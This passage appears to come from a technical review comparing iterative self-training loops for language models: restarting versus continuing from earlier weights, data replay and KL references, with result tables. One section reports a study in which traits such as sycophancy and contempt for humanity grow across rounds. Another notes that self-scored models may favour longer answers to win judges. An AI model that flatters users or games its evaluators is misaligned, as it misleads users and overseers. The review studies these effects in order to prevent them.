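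A later variant avoids retraining the model that solves the problems. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, train a solver, freeze it, and then train a second model, the translator, to turn the solver's solutions into a form that is easy to check. Training for legibility can't make the solver forget because its weights no longer change.

### When restarting also changes the data

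Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2LLM*, compared restarting the model each round with continuing to train it. Their loop starts with a small set of real seed examples. After each round of fine-tuning, the program tests the student model, Llama-2-7B, on the seed questions. For each question the student gets wrong, a teacher model, GPT-3.5, writes a similar example, which joins the training data for all later rounds.

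Two versions of the training loop ran for ten rounds from 100 seed examples on GSM8K (school mathematics) and CaseHOLD (legal questions). One restarted from the pretrained model each round, and the other continued from the previous round's model.

| Task | Starting weights | Generated examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Previous model | 230 | 14.71% |
| GSM8K | Pretrained model | 471 | 23.75% |
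| CaseHOLD | Previous model | 154 | 60.50% |
| CaseHOLD | Pretrained model | 198 | 64.50% |

Restarting gave better results on both tasks, but it also produced more data. The teacher writes one example per wrong answer, so on GSM8K the continued model must have missed about 23 of the 100 seed questions per round, and the restarted model about 47. The continued model did better than the restarted one on questions it had trained on but worse on new ones, which fits the researchers' explanation that continuing overfits the small seed set.

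The extra data could account for much of the difference. Including the seed examples, the continued GSM8K run ended with 330 examples and the restarted run with 571. Elsewhere in the paper, models fine-tuned once from the pretrained weights on real problems scored 9.63% with 373 examples and 19.86% with 571. That 10-point gap comes from the amount of data alone, and the gap between the continued and restarted runs was 9 points.

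On CaseHOLD, the totals were 254 and 298 examples. Models trained on real examples scored 33.94% with 225 examples and 37.11% with 298, so the 44 extra examples might account for about 2 of the 4 points. These estimates are rough because generated examples are not equivalent to real ones. When the teacher wrote 276 CaseHOLD examples all at once, a model trained on them from the pretrained weights scored 59.94%, slightly less than the continued model scored with 154.

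The smaller dataset was a result of continuing, because once a model has memorised the seed questions, its answers no longer reveal its weaknesses to the teacher. On this evidence, restarting was therefore the better of the two complete loops, but the experiment doesn't show that the pretrained weights were a better starting point. Training both the pretrained model and the continued model on each of the two final datasets would test that.

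### A cleaner comparison in the second round

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison with I-SHEEP, a loop in which a model writes its own instructions and answers, scores them, and trains on the ones it rates highly. They used Qwen-1.5 72B, which generated 10,000 examples per round before filtering. The table gives results on AlpacaEval, where another model judges the answers, and on the instruction-following test IFEval.

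| Starting weights and data | AlpacaEval, round 2 | AlpacaEval, round 3 | IFEval, round 2 | IFEval, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, newest data | 9.06 | 10.51 | 37.34 | 41.22 |
| Previous model, newest data | 7.76 | 8.45 | 38.45 | 38.63 |
| Base model, data from all rounds | 7.25 | 7.51 | 39.00 | 37.52 |

The second round is the fairest test of starting weights because the first round was identical in every version, so the same model wrote the new data for all of them. With only the newest data, restarting and continuing each led on three of the six reported scores in that round. In the third round, restarting led on all six, but by then different models had written the data, so its advantage may have come from better data as well as better starting weights.

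ReST-EM, which Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, alternates between sampling solutions to mathematics or coding problems and fine-tuning on the correct ones. Restarting from the base model each round gave about the same performance on the trained task as continuing from the previous round's model, but much better performance on other tasks.

### Which samples should the next round keep?

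In I-SHEEP, restarting on the data from all rounds gave a worse model in round 3 than restarting on the newest data alone. The older examples came from weaker models, so keeping them may have lowered the average quality. In ordinary replay, by contrast, data from an earlier round is usually just as correct as new data.

Meta's developers had the opposite experience with Llama 2 in 2023. In several rounds of training, the latest model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the developers fine-tuned on those. Up to the third version, they used only answers from the previous round. The model improved overall but lost some abilities, and the third version was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. The developers then added the best answers from all earlier rounds and reported that this fixed the problem, but gave no figures.

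The Llama 2 and I-SHEEP cases are compatible. Llama 2 kept only old samples that still scored well, and these could preserve skills that the latest model had lost. I-SHEEP also filtered its data, but each model scored its own output, so poor samples that an early model scored too leniently could have stayed in the pool. Rescoring all the stored samples with the latest judge would be a natural remedy.

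Filtering also makes a restart useful. DeepSeek's developers restarted more than once when they built R1. They reused the outputs of R1-Zero, and later sampled about 600,000 solutions from a checkpoint trained by RL on reasoning. They removed solutions that mixed languages or were hard to read, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the whole set before another stage of RL. Restarting from the base model kept out any flaw that the RL stage had introduced and the filter had caught, whereas continuing from the RL checkpoint would have left it in the weights.

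Filtering doesn't catch every flaw in the generated data. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, I-SHEEP's 72-billion-parameter model scored 7.97 after round 3 but only 5.45 after round 4, mainly because its second-turn answers got worse. The model restarted from the base weights every round, so the damage must have come from the data. Liang and colleagues think the likely cause is that the generated conversations all had only one turn.

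Another way to keep new flaws out of replayed data is to have the initialisation write it, as Jupiter-N's developers did.

### Loops that continue from the last model

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) started each round from the previous round's weights. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on a small set of human-written examples. In each of the next two rounds, the model wrote four answers to every prompt, scored them itself, and trained on pairs made of its best and worst answers. It trained only on the newest pairs, 3,964 in the first of these rounds and 6,942 in the second.

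They trained on these pairs with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against a frozen reference model. DPO has the same optimal policy as RL with a KL penalty, and its coefficient, β, plays the same role as the coefficient on that penalty.

The model won 9.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo before the two DPO rounds, 15.4% after the first and 20.4% after the second. Its own scoring also improved, matching human rankings on 81.7% of pairs at the end, up from 78.7% at the start, but its results on older benchmarks slowly fell.

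| Benchmark | Before DPO | After one DPO round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 85.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |

Yuan and colleagues describe these abilities as roughly maintained, which is fair for any single round. But four of the five scores fell in both rounds, so a longer loop would need monitoring in case the losses add up. The average answer became 2.3 times as long. Judges often prefer longer answers, so some of the rise in the win rate may reflect length. A model that scores its own answers could also reinforce a preference for length from round to round.

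*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that also updates the same model repeatedly. A person comments on the model's summary of a text, another language model writes several revisions, and the method selects the one that best follows the comment. The model that wrote the summaries then trains on the selected revisions, and the next round starts with new texts. The main experiments ran only one round, so they don't show whether restarting from the original model each round would have been better.

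Model-written data can move a model a long way. Scheurer and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3 on revisions written by a related model produced a larger KL divergence from its starting point, in both directions, than fine-tuning on human-written summaries. They had expected the reverse, and GPT-3 had assigned the revisions a lower loss than the human-written summaries before fine-tuning. The training was not on-policy, because GPT-3 had not written the revisions itself.

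### Do a model's traits grow from round to round?

If a model is slightly prone to flattering people, training on its own answers might make it more so every round. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this with seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. They trained a first model to show a trait, then trained each later model on its predecessor's output. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, its score out of 100 rose at least 15 points above the first model's.

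In the supervised runs, each model restarted from the original weights, so only the data could pass on the trait. The trait usually faded or stayed the same, and it grew in only 12 of the 270 runs that trained on free-form documents. Amplification was also fragile in runs that trained on chat answers. In one case, using 26 examples instead of 24 to train the first model made the trait fade instead of grow. When the researchers repeated a run in which sycophancy had grown, using the same first model but new random seeds, it grew again in 5 of 10 attempts. Superstitious optimism grew in none of 10.

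Restarting did not remove the traits, however. With enough data, one trait stayed about equally strong for 20 rounds.

The results were different with DPO, where the latest model's answers were used as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones, to imitate users who always like the newest version best. Traits grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous round's model, but this growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second round.

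Roe and colleagues conclude that limiting how many rounds build on one another is a good defence. But their DPO runs always used the round's starting model as the KL reference, so restarting from the original model changed both the starting weights and the reference. The reference alone could explain the result, because each time the reference changes, the same preference multiplies the odds of the trait again. Continuing from the last model while keeping the original as the reference would separate the two causes.

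In the supervised runs, amplification usually came with incoherent text, which often made the extreme models easy to spot. One model produced little but emojis. After repeated DPO, answers still scored fairly high for coherence, although in one example the sentences were much shorter by the fourth round. The tests used only 12 questions per trait and small training sets, so the results may not hold for large commercial models. The researchers suggest mixing supervised training on a fixed, curated dataset into the DPO loop, which would be a form of replay, but leave this for future work.

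### An older debate about replay and restarting

In 2020, researchers compared these remedies by training pairs of small translation models to cooperate. One model translated French into English, the other translated that English into German, and both were rewarded for good German. Over time, the English drifted from normal usage and became a private code.

One remedy, supervised self-play, mixed human translations into the training, which is replay. Yuchen Lu and colleagues proposed an alternative, *seeded iterated learning*. In each round, they copied the current model (the student) to make a teacher and trained the teacher on the game. They then trained the student to imitate the teacher's translations and discarded the teacher, so the weights trained directly on the game never reached the next round.

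In a second paper that year, the same group found that supervised self-play could collapse late in training, while seeded iterated learning gradually became worse at predicting human text. Combining the two methods reduced both problems. This suggests that restarting and replay protect against different kinds of drift, at least in small models playing a translation game.

### How the loops differ

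The table gives each loop's usual version. "Newest" means data generated for the current round.

| System | Starting weights | Data kept | KL reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier training, verifier | Initialisation | Solutions from all earlier provers | None |
| Prover-verifier training, prover | Initialisation | None | Initialisation |
| LLM2LLM | Initialisation | Seed data and all generated examples | None |
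| I-SHEEP | Initialisation | Newest | None |
| STaR | Initialisation | Newest | None |
| ReST-EM | Initialisation | Newest | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Initialisation for supervised stages, latest model for RL | Filtered samples from the RL checkpoint, plus other tasks | A recent copy of the model, in RL |
| Llama 2 | Not specified | Best samples from all rounds, after the third version | An earlier model, in RL only |
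| Language feedback | Previous model | Newest | None |
| Self-rewarding models | Previous model | Newest | Normally the previous model |
| Repeated DPO, continued | Previous model | Newest | Previous model |
| Repeated DPO, restarted | Initialisation | Newest | Initialisation |
| Seeded iterated learning | Student from before the game | Newest | None |
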